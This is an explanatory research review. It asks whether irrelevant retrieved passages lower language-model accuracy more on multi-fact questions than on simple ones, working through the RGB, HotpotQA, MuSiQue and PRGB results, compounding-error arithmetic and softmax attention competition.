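# Combining facts from several retrieved documents: why complex questions may suffer more from noisy retrieval than simple ones

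## Retrieved passages, complex questions and noise

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages from a document collection and adds them to a language model's input before the model answers a question. This lets the model use facts it never learned in training, such as recent news or a company's own files. Some of the fetched passages are useless for the question, and researchers call these noise. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that noise hurts accuracy sooner on questions that need facts from several passages than on questions that one passage can answer. They guessed that this happens because passages that help with one part of a question may act as noise for the other part. How far this holds depends a good deal on how one defines noise and complexity, and on how one marks the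 answers.

### From question to answer

Developers of a RAG system first cut their documents into short passages. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) splits the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words. When a question comes in, a retriever scores the passages by how well they match it. A "dense" retriever uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, q and d, and the score is their dot product, q · d. Older retrievers such as BM25 score passages by the words they share with the question. Some systems then use a slower model, a re-ranker, to reorder the best few dozen results. The system puts the top k passages, often five or ten, into the language model's input with an instruction and the question, and the model writes its answer from that input.

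A retrieved passage may not contain the answer, because the retriever scores passages by how similar they are to the question. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when Abraham Lincoln was born and a passage with his eldest son's birth date. Builders could give the model only the top result, but the retriever often ranks the useful passage lower, so they include several and accept that some will be useless. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on three sets of mostly simple questions. As the number of passages, k, grew, the share of questions with at least one useful passage in the input soon levelled off, especially with a re-ranker, while the proportion of useful passages kept falling. Beyond about ten passages, extra ones added little except noise.

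### Simple, chain and parallel questions

A simple question is one that a single passage can answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example "What color was John Wilkes Booth's hair?", taken from a collection of real search queries. The answer is "jet-black".

A complex question needs facts from two or more passages. In a chain question, the reader must find one fact before looking for the next. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The reader needs one passage to learn that the first president was Sam Nujoma, and another to learn that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. Researchers call each step a hop, and chain questions "multi-hop".

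In a parallel question the parts are independent, and the reader puts the results together at the end. The standing example here comes from Chen and colleagues: "Who were the MVPs of Super Bowl 2022 and 2023?" (The MVP, or most valuable player, is the award for the best player in the final of the American football season.) The answer is Cooper Kupp and Patrick Mahomes. A retriever might return these three passages:

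- *Needed for 2022:* "On 13 February 2022 the Los Angeles Rams beat the Cincinnati Bengals in the Super Bowl. Rams receiver Cooper Kupp won the MVP award."
- *Needed for 2023:* "On 12 February 2023 the Kansas City Chiefs beat the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Chiefs quarterback Patrick Mahomes won the MVP award."
- *Not needed:* "On 7 February 2021 the Tampa Bay Buccaneers beat the Kansas City Chiefs in the Super Bowl. Buccaneers quarterback Tom Brady won the MVP award."

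### Gold passages and distractors

The Kupp and Mahomes passages are gold passages because each contains a fact needed to answer the question. The Brady passage contains no such fact, so it is a distractor, and it is a hard distractor because it is on the question's topic. A passage about great apes would be a random distractor.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of distractor have different effects. In the 2024 experiments of Cuconasu and colleagues, top-ranked passages without the answer lowered accuracy, while passages picked at random from Wikipedia did no such harm and in some set-ups raised accuracy, by as much as 35%. Amiraz and colleagues turned hardness into a number. They give a model the question and one irrelevant passage, tell it to decline if the passage holds no answer, and compute

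distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines | question, passage).

Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) classed a passage as hard if it scored above 0.8 on this scale, a stricter test than merely being on topic. Adding one hard passage to an input with one useful passage and otherwise weak distractors lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy by about six points. With dense retrievers, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard passage in the top ten. Better retrievers returned more of them, presumably because passages that a good retriever wrongly ranks as relevant can also mislead the language model.

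The benchmark of Chen and colleagues contains only on-topic noise, because they define noisy documents as relevant to the question but without any information about the answer. The Super Bowl example illustrates their conjecture about complex questions, mutual noise. For someone looking only for the 2022 winner, the Mahomes passage has the same fault as the Brady passage, since both cover the right award but the wrong year.

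The noise ratio is the share of passages in the input that are distractors. It is convenient for experiments, but at the same ratio a complex question can have less support than a simple one. Suppose the input always holds five passages. At a noise ratio of 0.8, one gold passage remains. That is enough for a simple question, but it supports only half of the Super Bowl question unless it happens to cover both years. At 0.4, three gold passages remain. All three contain the answer to a simple question, while for the Super Bowl question they are divided between two facts.

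Measuring the effect of noise requires a baseline without it. In the gold-only condition, the model receives only the gold passages, so any mistake has some other cause. Cuconasu and colleagues show one such mistake, in which a model received a single passage stating that Han Solo won the Millennium Falcon from Lando Calrissian, but still named Han Solo as the ship's owner before Han Solo.

### Marking the answers

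The two traditional scores go back to *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension test. Exact match gives full marks if the answer is identical to a reference answer, apart from punctuation and articles, and zero otherwise. Many RAG studies use a looser version, which Chen and colleagues also call exact matching: the output counts as correct if it contains the reference answer somewhere. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. With precision P (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) and recall R (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer),

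F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the reference is "Barack Obama" and the model writes "President Barack Obama", P is 2/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

A model that answers the Super Bowl question with only "Cooper Kupp" gets half of the answer right. Its token F1 is about 0.67 (P = 1, R = 2/4), but its exact match score is zero under both the strict and looser versions. Strict exact match would also reject "Patrick Mahomes and Cooper Kupp" if the reference lists the names in the opposite order. The looser version can accept either order if it checks the names one by one, but it still needs both names in an accepted spelling, which doubles the chances of a wording mismatch. Exact match therefore lowers scores on two-part answers even when the model handles each part as well as it would a simple question. Part of this drop is compounding, the fall in accuracy that comes merely from having several things to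 get right. Most chain questions avoid the wording problem because they end in a single name or date.

A newer method is to have a second language model compare the answer with the reference and grade it. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked all three methods against human judgement on 1,288 answers. Exact match correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.22 and F1 at 0.40, while the best model grader reached 0.85. Models differ in how well they grade, and only 27 of the 54 tested in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reached the top tier for agreement with people. Using a model as the grader avoids most disputes over wording, but it may not give credit for a partial answer. For example, the grading instructions of Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) list "Malia" as an incorrect answer to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children.

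### The question sets and their shortcuts

Much of the evidence comes from three collections of questions. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia article. It has over 320,000 examples, according to *ReQA* (2019), and researchers mostly use it as a source of simple questions.

HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, which Yang, Qi and colleagues paid online workers to write from pairs of Wikipedia passages (*HotpotQA*, 2018). According to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023), 80% are "bridge" questions, mostly chains, and 20% are comparisons, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. Comparisons are parallel questions with a small calculation at the end. In the usual test format, each question comes with its two gold passages and eight on-topic distractors, a noise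 ratio of 0.8. When Yang and colleagues made their 2018 system search all of Wikipedia instead, its F1 fell from 59 to 30 on bridge questions but only from 55 to 51 on comparisons. They attributed the difference to search, because a comparison usually names both of its subjects, whereas a bridge question omits the name that would lead to the second passage. These drops combine the effects of missing gold passages and added noise, so they are weak evidence about noise alone.

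MuSiQue contains about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, and researchers were still using it in November 2026, for instance in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026). Trivedi and colleagues built it by joining simple questions. Some of the resulting questions are plain chains, and in others a later step depends on two independent facts. Each question comes with 20 passages, and the distractors are gold passages for other simple questions in the pool. Because the total is fixed at 20, the noise ratio is 0.9 for a two-hop question and 0.8 for a four-hop question, so in this set questions that need more facts have slightly less noise.

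MuSiQue exists because many HotpotQA questions have shortcuts. One is about the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. Answering it seems to take two steps, from the reserve to the bonobo and from the bonobo to "pygmy chimpanzee". But Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, point out that only one of the ten passages is about an animal, so a reader can skip the first step. They sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that 27 needed both passages. Another 35 had distractors too weak to rule out this kind of shortcut, 26 contained redundant clues, 8 were simple questions, and 4 had faulty answers. People who saw only one of the two gold passages still scored 82 F1, against 87 for people who saw everything.

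Yang and colleagues had estimated that one passage can answer only about 6% of questions. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, since the lower one is close to Min's 8 simple questions, and most of the rest depends on which distractors are present. MuSiQue is harder to answer from one passage, though not impossible. A model that Trivedi and colleagues restricted to one passage scored 65 F1 on HotpotQA and 32 on MuSiQue.

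Shortcuts can bias a comparison between simple and complex questions in either direction. If many questions labelled complex are really simple, the two groups will look more alike than they should. But a shortcut that depends on weak distractors disappears once the distractors get harder, and the resulting fall in accuracy can be mistaken for difficulty combining facts. For example, Min and colleagues tested a model that read each passage separately and so could not combine facts across them, yet its F1 on HotpotQA fell from 67 to 47 when they swapped in distractors chosen to mislead it.

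How complex a question is therefore depends partly on the documents available. *Measuring Retrieval Complexity in Question Answering Systems* (Gabburo, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) contrasts asking whether lions are bigger than tigers, which some web page has probably answered, with asking whether they are bigger than freezers, which probably none has. Similarly, a page that lists every MVP by year would answer the Super Bowl question in one passage.

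### Three claims in one

Chen and colleagues wrote that complex problems are "more vulnerable to interference from noise". Three separate claims tend to travel together under that description:

1. Complex questions are harder: even in the gold-only condition, accuracy on them is lower than on simple questions.
2. Noise lowers accuracy on complex questions.
3. Noise lowers accuracy on complex questions by more than it does on simple ones.

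Evidence that complex questions are harder, or that noise hurts them, is easily mistaken for evidence that noise hurts them more than simple ones. Suppose that noise lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 80% on simple questions and from 60% to 50% on complex ones. Complex questions are then harder, and noise hurts them, but accuracy falls by ten points in both groups. Mutual noise is meant to explain an extra loss on complex questions, and there is no extra loss in this example.

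## The 2023 benchmark study that made the claim

The claim that noise hurts complex questions sooner comes from comparing scores on two tests in the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB). Chen and colleagues built RGB to find out where the language models of 2023 went wrong with retrieved passages. One of the two tests measures how well a model finds an answer among distractors, and the other measures how well it combines facts from several passages. RGB also tests whether a model declines unanswerable questions and notices false statements.

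### Questions from the news

Chen and colleagues built their questions from recent news articles so that models could not rely on what they had learned in training and would need the retrieved passages. They had ChatGPT write a question and answer about the event in each article, checked the answers by hand, and dropped questions that a search engine could not easily answer. For each remaining question, they fetched ten web pages through Google, cut the text into passages of at most 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and kept the 30 that a dense retriever scored highest, along with Google's snippets. They labeled passages that contained the answer as gold and the rest as distractors.

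This produced 300 simple questions in English and 300 in Chinese. Chen and colleagues made 100 complex questions in each language by expanding or rewriting simple ones until the answer had more than one part. For example, "Who won the MVP of Super Bowl 2023?" became a question about both 2022 and 2023. RGB is poor evidence about chain questions because the complex examples in the paper are all parallel questions, such as those asking for the launch dates of two ChatGPT products or the men's and women's champions of one tennis tournament.

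Each input includes five passages. The instructions warn the model that the passages may contain noise or errors, and give it a fixed sentence to use if the answer is not in them. Answers are scored by a looser form of exact match, so a partly correct answer gets no credit.

Chen and colleagues tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and five open models with six or seven billion parameters. All six are now obsolete, and their scores matter mainly because the claim is based on them.

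### The scores

On simple English questions, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 96.33% without distractors to 94.67%, 94.00%, 90.00% and 76.00% at noise ratios of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. On complex English questions, it fell from 55% without distractors to 51% at 0.2 and 34% at 0.4, the highest ratio Chen and colleagues report for complex questions.

The table gives the accuracy of all six models in per cent, at noise ratios of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 for simple questions and 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for complex ones.

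| Model | English, simple | English, complex | Chinese, simple | Chinese, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96 / 94 / 76 | 55 / 51 / 34 | 96 / 91 / 71 | 63 / 58 / 47 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 94 / 89 / 71 | 45 / 36 / 35 | 94 / 89 / 69 | 60 / 53 / 52 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 91 / 83 / 57 | 34 / 32 / 21 | 87 / 77 / 54 | 44 / 43 / 32 |
| Vicuna-7B | 88 / 86 / 60 | 60 / 53 / 43 | 86 / 77 / 50 | 43 / 36 / 25 |
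| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94 / 91 / 74 | 55 / 50 / 37 | 94 / 88 / 69 | 67 / 56 / 55 |
| BELLE-7B | 83 / 79 / 65 | 40 / 34 / 24 | 92 / 85 / 68 | 49 / 41 / 38 |

The results appear to support the claim. As the noise ratio rose from 0 to 0.4, every model lost more accuracy on complex questions than on simple ones, in both English and Chinese. The average loss in English was 16 points on complex questions and 4 on simple ones, compared with 13 and 7 in Chinese.

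The size of the effect varies a lot. ChatGPT's 21-point fall in English is the largest of the twelve, while ChatGLM-6B in Chinese lost 8 points on complex questions and 5 on simple ones. The timing also varies. Most of ChatGPT's English loss came between ratios of 0.2 and 0.4, whereas ChatGLM-6B had lost 9 of its 10 English points by 0.2. Some of this variation is probably chance, because a score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points. Even the scores on simple questions, which are based on 300 questions, differ between research teams. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) reports ChatGPT's accuracy on the same benchmark as 91.7%, 91.3%, 85.0% and 77.3% at ratios of 0.2 to 0.8. These scores also fall slowly and then steeply, but one of them differs from the original by five points.

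On complex questions, the low scores without noise are much more striking than the effect of adding it. With no distractors, the best English score was 60%, achieved by Vicuna-7B, which was second from last on simple questions.

Chen and colleagues compared complex and simple questions using statistical significance at the 0.05 level. For complex questions, they wrote, "Performance decline becomes significant when the noise ratio is 0.4", while for simple questions it becomes significant only at 0.8. They concluded that complex questions are more vulnerable to noise, although comparing two separate significance results does not test the difference between the question types. They speculated that the cause was mutual noise, meaning that the facts for the separate parts of a question "can be considered as noise to each other", but ran no experiment to check this.

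### Mistakes without any distractors

The nearest thing to a check in the paper is an analysis of errors. Chen and colleagues went through the wrong answers that ChatGLM2-6B gave to complex questions at a noise ratio of 0, and sorted them into four groups:

- *Merging, 28%.* The model gives the answer to one part for both parts. Asked which groups France and Germany were in at the 2022 World Cup, it put both in Group D. Germany was in Group E.
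- *Ignoring, 28%.* The model answers one part and leaves out the other. Asked for the Super Bowl MVPs of 2022 and 2023, it named only Cooper Kupp.
- *Misalignment, 6%.* The model attaches a fact to the wrong part. Asked for the Best Picture winners of 2022 and 2023, it said that *CODA* won in 2023. *CODA* won in 2022, and *Everything Everywhere All at Once* won in 2023.
- *Errors of the kinds that occur on simple questions, 38%.* One such kind is confusing similar concepts. Asked a simple question about Tesla's revenue in early 2022, the model gave $16.86 billion, the revenue from cars alone, when the total was $18.76 billion.

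Misalignment is the kind of error mutual noise should produce. The model used a passage about the 2022 award to answer the question about 2023, just as it might have used a passage about 2021. Merging could have the same cause if the passage about France interfered with finding the answer for Germany, but the model may never have searched for that answer separately. Ignoring is hard to attribute to mutual noise, since a model that names only Kupp has found the right fact for 2022 and given no wrong one for 2023.

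It is harder to tell whether mutual noise caused the errors that also occur on simple questions. In several of Chen and colleagues' examples for simple questions, the model was given a misleading distractor. When asked whom the tennis player Iga Swiatek beat to win the 2022 Qatar Open, it named Ons Jabeur, whom she beat at that year's US Open, because another passage was about the US Open. If the input contained only gold passages, such a misleading passage would have to belong to the other part of the question, which is mutual noise. But a model can also misread a single passage, such as one that lists both of Tesla's revenue figures, and Chen and colleagues do not say how often each happened. Mutual noise therefore clearly explains 6% of the errors, and at most 72% if it also caused every merging error and every error of a kind that also occurs on simple questions.

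Chen and colleagues attribute the errors specific to complex questions mainly to a limited understanding of the question, and suggest having the model break the question into steps. This explanation differs from mutual noise, because a model that treats a two-part question as a single question will fail even when its passages are clean. The analysis covers only the model with the lowest English score on complex questions, and only inputs without distractors, so it cannot show which errors become more common as noise rises.

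### Counting noise separately for each part

One can make the conjecture exact by counting noise from the side of each part, so that a passage about 2023 counts as a distractor for the 2022 half of the Super Bowl question. If g of the k passages in the input are gold for one part, then

effective noise ratio for that part = 1 − g/k.

By this count, a complex question never has a noise ratio of zero, unless a single passage covers both parts. Its lowest ratio depends on how the benchmark's public code divides the gold passages between the parts. The code page, *An implementation for Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives five passages as the default. For a complex question, the program takes one gold passage for each part, then adds more from each part in turn until it reaches the target number of gold passages, and fills any remaining places with distractors.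 At a nominal ratio of 0, a two-part question gets three gold passages for one part and two for the other. It gets two and two at 0.2, and two and one at 0.4. If the search found too few gold passages, the program uses more distractors, so the effective ratios can be higher.

The scores on simple questions show how well ChatGPT finds one fact at each noise ratio. Multiplying the accuracies for the two parts of a complex question gives an expected score for the whole question. This assumes that ChatGPT handles each part as well as a simple question with the same effective noise ratio, and that success on one part does not depend on success on the other. The calculation uses the published English scores but does not appear in the paper.

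| Nominal noise ratio | Gold passages per part | Effective noise ratios | Expected accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 2 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.94 × 0.90 = 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 2 and 2 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 2 and 1 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.90 × 0.76 = 0.68 | 0.34 |

The expected scores are far too high, by 30 points at noise ratios of 0 and 0.2 and by 34 points at 0.4. But the expected fall as the ratio rises from 0 to 0.4 is fairly close, at 16 points against 21 observed. Among the other models, some lost more than expected, such as BELLE-7B (16 points against 10), and some lost less, such as ChatGLM-6B (10 against 16). Across all six models, the average fall in English was 15.8 points, against 16.4 expected. In Chinese it was 12.8 points, against 16.6 expected.

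Without mutual noise, the calculation predicts the fall in accuracy much less well. If each part had only the nominal noise ratio, ChatGPT's expected accuracy would be 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.93 at a ratio of 0 and 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.88 at 0.4, a loss of about 4 points. So counting each part's gold passages as noise for the other part roughly accounts for the steeper decline, at least in percentage points. In proportion, ChatGPT still lost more than predicted: 38% of its starting accuracy, compared with 19% in the calculation with mutual noise. On this reading, complex questions are no more fragile than pairs of simple questions would be in the same conditions, and they look more fragile because the nominal ratio understates their noise.

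The loss of gold passages could also explain these scores. RGB always uses five passages, so each extra distractor replaces a gold passage and gives the model fewer chances to find the fact. On simple questions, ChatGPT's largest loss, 14 points, came when the number of gold passages fell from two to one. At a nominal ratio of 0.4, one half of a complex question also has only one gold passage. The expected scores would be the same if the passages about the other half did no harm and the model merely benefited from seeing a fact repeated. RGB cannot separate the two explanations because it never changes the number of distractors while keeping the number of gold passages fixed.

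Mutual noise also explains little of the low starting point. It lowers ChatGPT's expected accuracy without distractors from 93% to 85%, but the observed figure is 55%, so the other 30 points must have another cause. Passages about the other half of the question may be worse than ordinary distractors, since they fully answer an almost identical question. Leaving out or merging parts must also account for some of the gap, and mismatches in wording for some more.

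Errors in the data are another possible explanation. In March 2024 the maintainers of the code page published corrected files for the simple questions, after removing wrongly sorted passages, adding gold passages and fixing some answers. They list no such correction for the complex questions.

### Newer models on the same questions

Later results suggest that faulty data is not the main reason. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, ran RGB with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It scored 82%, 79% and 80% on complex questions at noise ratios of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Since it was given the same kind of input as ChatGPT and marked the same way, most of the questions must have been answerable.

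GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on complex questions barely changed with noise, and Amamou and colleagues report no decline on simple questions either. The effect Chen and colleagues described had shrunk to two points, too little to distinguish from chance with 100 questions. Better reading may not fully explain this. The questions concern events of 2022 and 2023, which were new to the models of the time but were probably in GPT-4o-mini's training data. Amamou and colleagues think its stored knowledge helped it answer despite the noise.

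They also had GPT-4o-mini extract the people, things and relations in the five passages into a graph, which the answering model used instead of the raw passages. With RGB's original instructions adapted to this format, GPT-3.5's accuracy on complex questions without distractors was 84%, compared with 55% from raw passages. (GPT-3.5's baseline figures, including the 55%, are identical to those of Chen and colleagues, so they probably don't come from a new run.) At a noise ratio of 0.4, its accuracy was 71% instead of 34%. GPT-3.5's difficulty was apparently not in combining two facts, since it could do so once GPT-4o-mini had extracted them, although GPT-4o-mini may have done some of the combining when it built the graph.

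### Successors to RGB

News questions become less useful as models learn the news. *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the facts. It uses passages that language models wrote with a blank in place of the key fact, and fills the blank with several different values in turn. In one passage, a performance of Mozart's "Turkish March" takes place on 9 November 1786. A model cannot answer from memory, because the correct answer is whatever the passage contains on that run.

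PRGB has 3,887 English and 3,387 Chinese questions. Its "filtering" questions are simple questions with distractors, and its "combination" questions are complex questions, mostly of the parallel kind. In the main test each question comes with up to nine distractors: four on unrelated subjects, four on closely related ones, and one with general information that may conflict with the specific fact. These are some of the English scores, in per cent:

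| Model | Filtering | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 85.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.2 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning before it answers | 90.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, answering directly | 84.4 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.9 | 56.8 |

Complex questions were still harder for the models of 2025, but the gap was much smaller than in 2023. Much of the gap comes from compounding errors. GPT-4o scored 81.6% on filtering questions, so we would expect it to get two of them right 67% of the time (0.816 × 0.816), which is almost the same as its combination score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same calculation gives 90%, about five points above its actual combination score.

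The combination questions also come in several types, and two-part questions like those in RGB are the easiest. Tan and colleagues give separate results for five Qwen2.5 models. (The caption describes them as English, but the totals match the Chinese scores elsewhere in the paper, so this comparison uses the Chinese filtering scores.) On two-part questions, such as which countries hosted the 2016 and 2020 Olympics, the models scored 74%, 79%, 85%, 84% and 87%, from smallest to largest. Squaring their filtering scores gives 69%, 80%, 85%, 86% and 87%, so these models lost hardly anything beyond what having to find two facts would explain.

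The models did much worse when the question did not show how many facts to look for. When asked for a full list, such as every host city of a World Cup, the smallest model scored 40% and the largest 73%. When the answer varied between passages, as with the shape of eucalyptus leaves in different species, they scored 29% and 75%. GPT-4o gave the leaf shape of one eucalyptus species and left out the other. This resembles the ignoring errors of 2023, and reasoning before answering seems to help with it. On the Chinese questions, reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's combination score from 60% to 76%, while its filtering score stayed at about 90%. Compounding cannot explain this gain, because the model had not become better at finding single facts.

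PRGB does not settle whether noise lowers accuracy more on complex questions than on simple ones. When Tan and colleagues kept five distractors but made them harder, the smallest Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on Chinese filtering questions fell from 95% to 81%. But they varied the noise only for filtering questions. *SKA-Bench* (2025), which applies similar tests to tables and knowledge graphs, varies complexity instead. It groups its combination questions by whether they need two, three, four or more pieces of information, but keeps the size of the input fixed.

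## What theory predicts

Noise could harm answers to complex questions more than answers to simple ones for at least three reasons. A complex question requires more facts, so the model has more chances to miss one. Its gold passages may compete with each other for the model's attention, which is close to what Chen and colleagues meant by mutual noise. The task may also exceed what a model can process in one pass. Each explanation has a formula, and the formulas give different predictions about when the extra harm should appear.

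### Compounding

Suppose a model finds each needed fact with probability p, and finding one fact makes it neither more nor less likely to find another. If a question needs k facts,

accuracy = p^k.

When noise lowers p, the probability of getting each fact right, from 0.95 to 0.85, accuracy on simple questions falls by 10 points. On two-fact questions it falls from 0.95² = 0.90 to 0.85² = 0.72, a loss of 18 points, and on four-fact questions from 0.81 to 0.52. These larger losses come from compounding, since the example assumes that passages do not interfere with each other. To show that they do interfere, a study would have to find a loss larger than compounding alone would produce.

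Two-fact questions lose percentage points faster than simple ones only while p is above 0.5, because the slope of p² is 2p. If noise lowers p from 0.45 to 0.35, simple questions lose 10 points, while two-fact accuracy falls from 0.20 to 0.12, a loss of 8 points. In proportion, complex questions still lose more (40% against 22%). Failures to combine the facts also shrink the loss in points. If a model that has found both facts combines them correctly only 60% of the time, whatever the noise, its accuracy falls from 0.54 to 0.43 instead of from 0.90 to 0.72. This matters for RGB, where ChatGPT got only 55% of complex questions right even without distractors.

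In *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) model success on a chain question by multiplying the chances of success at each step, given that the model got all the earlier steps right. If each of these chances is at least 95%, a four-step chain succeeds at least 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. The calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent, but scores on separate simple questions can't be used as the chances for each step.

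The same reasoning applies to search. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, consider an agent that must find all k targets among N items but can inspect only T of them, chosen at random. Its chance of success is about (T/N)^k. The exact chance is slightly lower because each target found uses up one of the T inspections. With 50 inspections, 100 items and two targets, the exact chance is 50/100 × 49/99, or about 24.7%, while the approximation gives 25%.

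Language models are more likely to have errors that go together. If a question involves obscure names, for instance, a model may well miss both facts. If ρ is the correlation between success on one fact and success on the other, two-fact accuracy becomes

accuracy = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With ρ = 0.5, the fall in the first example is 14 points, from 0.93 to 0.79. With ρ = 1, the model finds either both facts or neither, and the fall is 10 points, the same as on simple questions. So the extra loss from compounding shrinks as the errors coincide more often.

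But noise could also change the correlation between errors. Suppose that the two facts' errors always coincide in a clean input, giving an accuracy of 0.95, but are independent in a noisy one, giving 0.85² = 0.72. Accuracy then falls by 23 points, five more than p^k predicts, even though no gold passage has interfered with another. A loss slightly larger than p^k predicts is therefore weak evidence of mutual noise.

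Results from Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, give some idea of how correlated errors in finding two facts are in practice. They gave models 1,246 two-fact questions from MuSiQue with 18 passages each, and placed the two gold passages in the first, middle or last third of the input. Ministral-8B, a small open model, answered 29.7% correctly with both gold passages in the first third and 18.7% with both in the middle third. If the model finds the two facts independently, and both are equally hard to find in a given position, placing one passage in the first third and the other in the middle third should give the geometric mean of these scores, 23.6%. If its errors coincide perfectly, accuracy should match the worse position, 18.7%. The actual score was 21.5%. Qwen2.5-14B's scores also fell between the two predictions for all three pairs of positions. Zhang and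 colleagues call this a "weakest link" effect, because accuracy falls below the average of the two positions, towards the worse one. Compounding with moderately correlated errors would also produce this pattern.

Compounding is more a baseline than an explanation, because it takes p, the probability of getting each fact right, as given and doesn't explain why noise lowers it. It can account for scores like GPT-4o's on PRGB, which nearly matched the square of its accuracy on simple questions, but not for ChatGPT's score on RGB, which was far below what compounding predicts.

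### Competition for attention

Attention offers a possible reason. Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that gather information from earlier tokens whenever they produce a new one. The parts that do this are called attention heads, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them. Each head turns the current token i into a list of numbers called a query, qᵢ, and every available token j into another list called a key, kⱼ. It then computes a score, or logit, for each pair:

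zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the lists. The softmax function converts these logits into attention weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zᵢₗ).

The weights add up to 1, so if one passage gains attention, others must lose it. The exponential makes small differences between logits matter a lot. A token whose logit is 2.3 higher than another's gets about ten times the weight.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, use this to work out how much attention a gold passage gets among distractors. Their inputs mix hard distractors with weaker ones. Let p now stand for the share of distractors that are hard, instead of the probability of finding a fact. Let Δₕ be the average gap between the logits of the gold passage and those of the hard distractors, and Δₑ the gap for the weaker ones. The derivation then takes three steps:

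1. Relative to a token in the gold passage, a token in a hard distractor has weight e^(−Δₕ), and a token in a weaker distractor has weight e^(−Δₑ). (This treats every token in a passage as if it had the passage's average logit.)
2. With T distractor tokens in all, the hard ones contribute pT·e^(−Δₕ) to the total, and the weaker ones contribute (1 − p)T·e^(−Δₑ).
3. Writing a = T·e^(−Δₑ) and b = T·e^(−Δₕ), with c for the question and instructions, the gold passage's share of attention is

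1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c).

The published proof does not divide a, b and c by the number of tokens in the gold passage, though strictly it should. Doing so changes the height of the curve but not the ratio b/a, which mostly determines its shape. If D is the denominator, the slope of the curve is −(b − a)/D². Because b is larger than a, D grows as p rises, so each additional hard distractor reduces attention to the gold passage by less than the one before.

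Gao and colleagues measured the gaps in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using only the 1–2% of attention heads most responsible for finding relevant text. The gold passage scored about 7–10 higher than weak distractors but only 2–3 higher than hard ones. The two gaps differed by 5.83 on average, so a token in a hard distractor received about e^5.83 ≈ 340 times as much attention as a token in a weak one. This difference was largest, at 8.0, when only 1% of the distractors were hard, and shrank to 4.1 when 90% were, so the first few hard distractors have even more influence than the formula with fixed gaps implies.

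For example, with 128,000 distractor tokens and a gold passage of 125 tokens, the gap might be 8.5 for easy distractors and 2.5 for hard ones. If we ignore the question and instructions, the gold passage's share of the attention falls from 83% with no hard distractors to 49% when 1% are hard, 10% when 10% are hard, and 1% when all are, so most of the drop comes from the first 10%.

### The first 10% of hard distractors

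Accuracy also fell steeply at first, though by much less than attention. Gao and colleagues tested four models on three sets of mostly simple questions (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA) and on HotpotQA. They kept the input length fixed and replaced weak distractors with hard ones from Wikipedia. In one version, the weak distractors were a repeated sentence about green grass and blue sky. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent for that version with 0%, 10% and 100% hard distractors, using inputs of 128,000 tokens.

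| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 / 29 / 23 | 68.5 / 35 / 25 | 61.5 / 43.5 / 31.5 | 51 / 26 / 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87 / 72.5 / 62 | 96 / 83.5 / 77.5 | 92 / 78.5 / 75 | 70 / 47.5 / 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68 / 45.5 / 32.5 | 81 / 41 / 32 | 86 / 47 / 28 | 68.5 / 35 / 18.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 / 84.5 / 77.5 | 99.5 / 95.5 / 87 | 98 / 94 / 80 | 90 / 76 / 69 |

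For Llama-3.1-8B, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the total loss on Natural Questions and all of it on HotpotQA. If every hard distractor did equal damage, the first 10% would have caused 10% of the loss.

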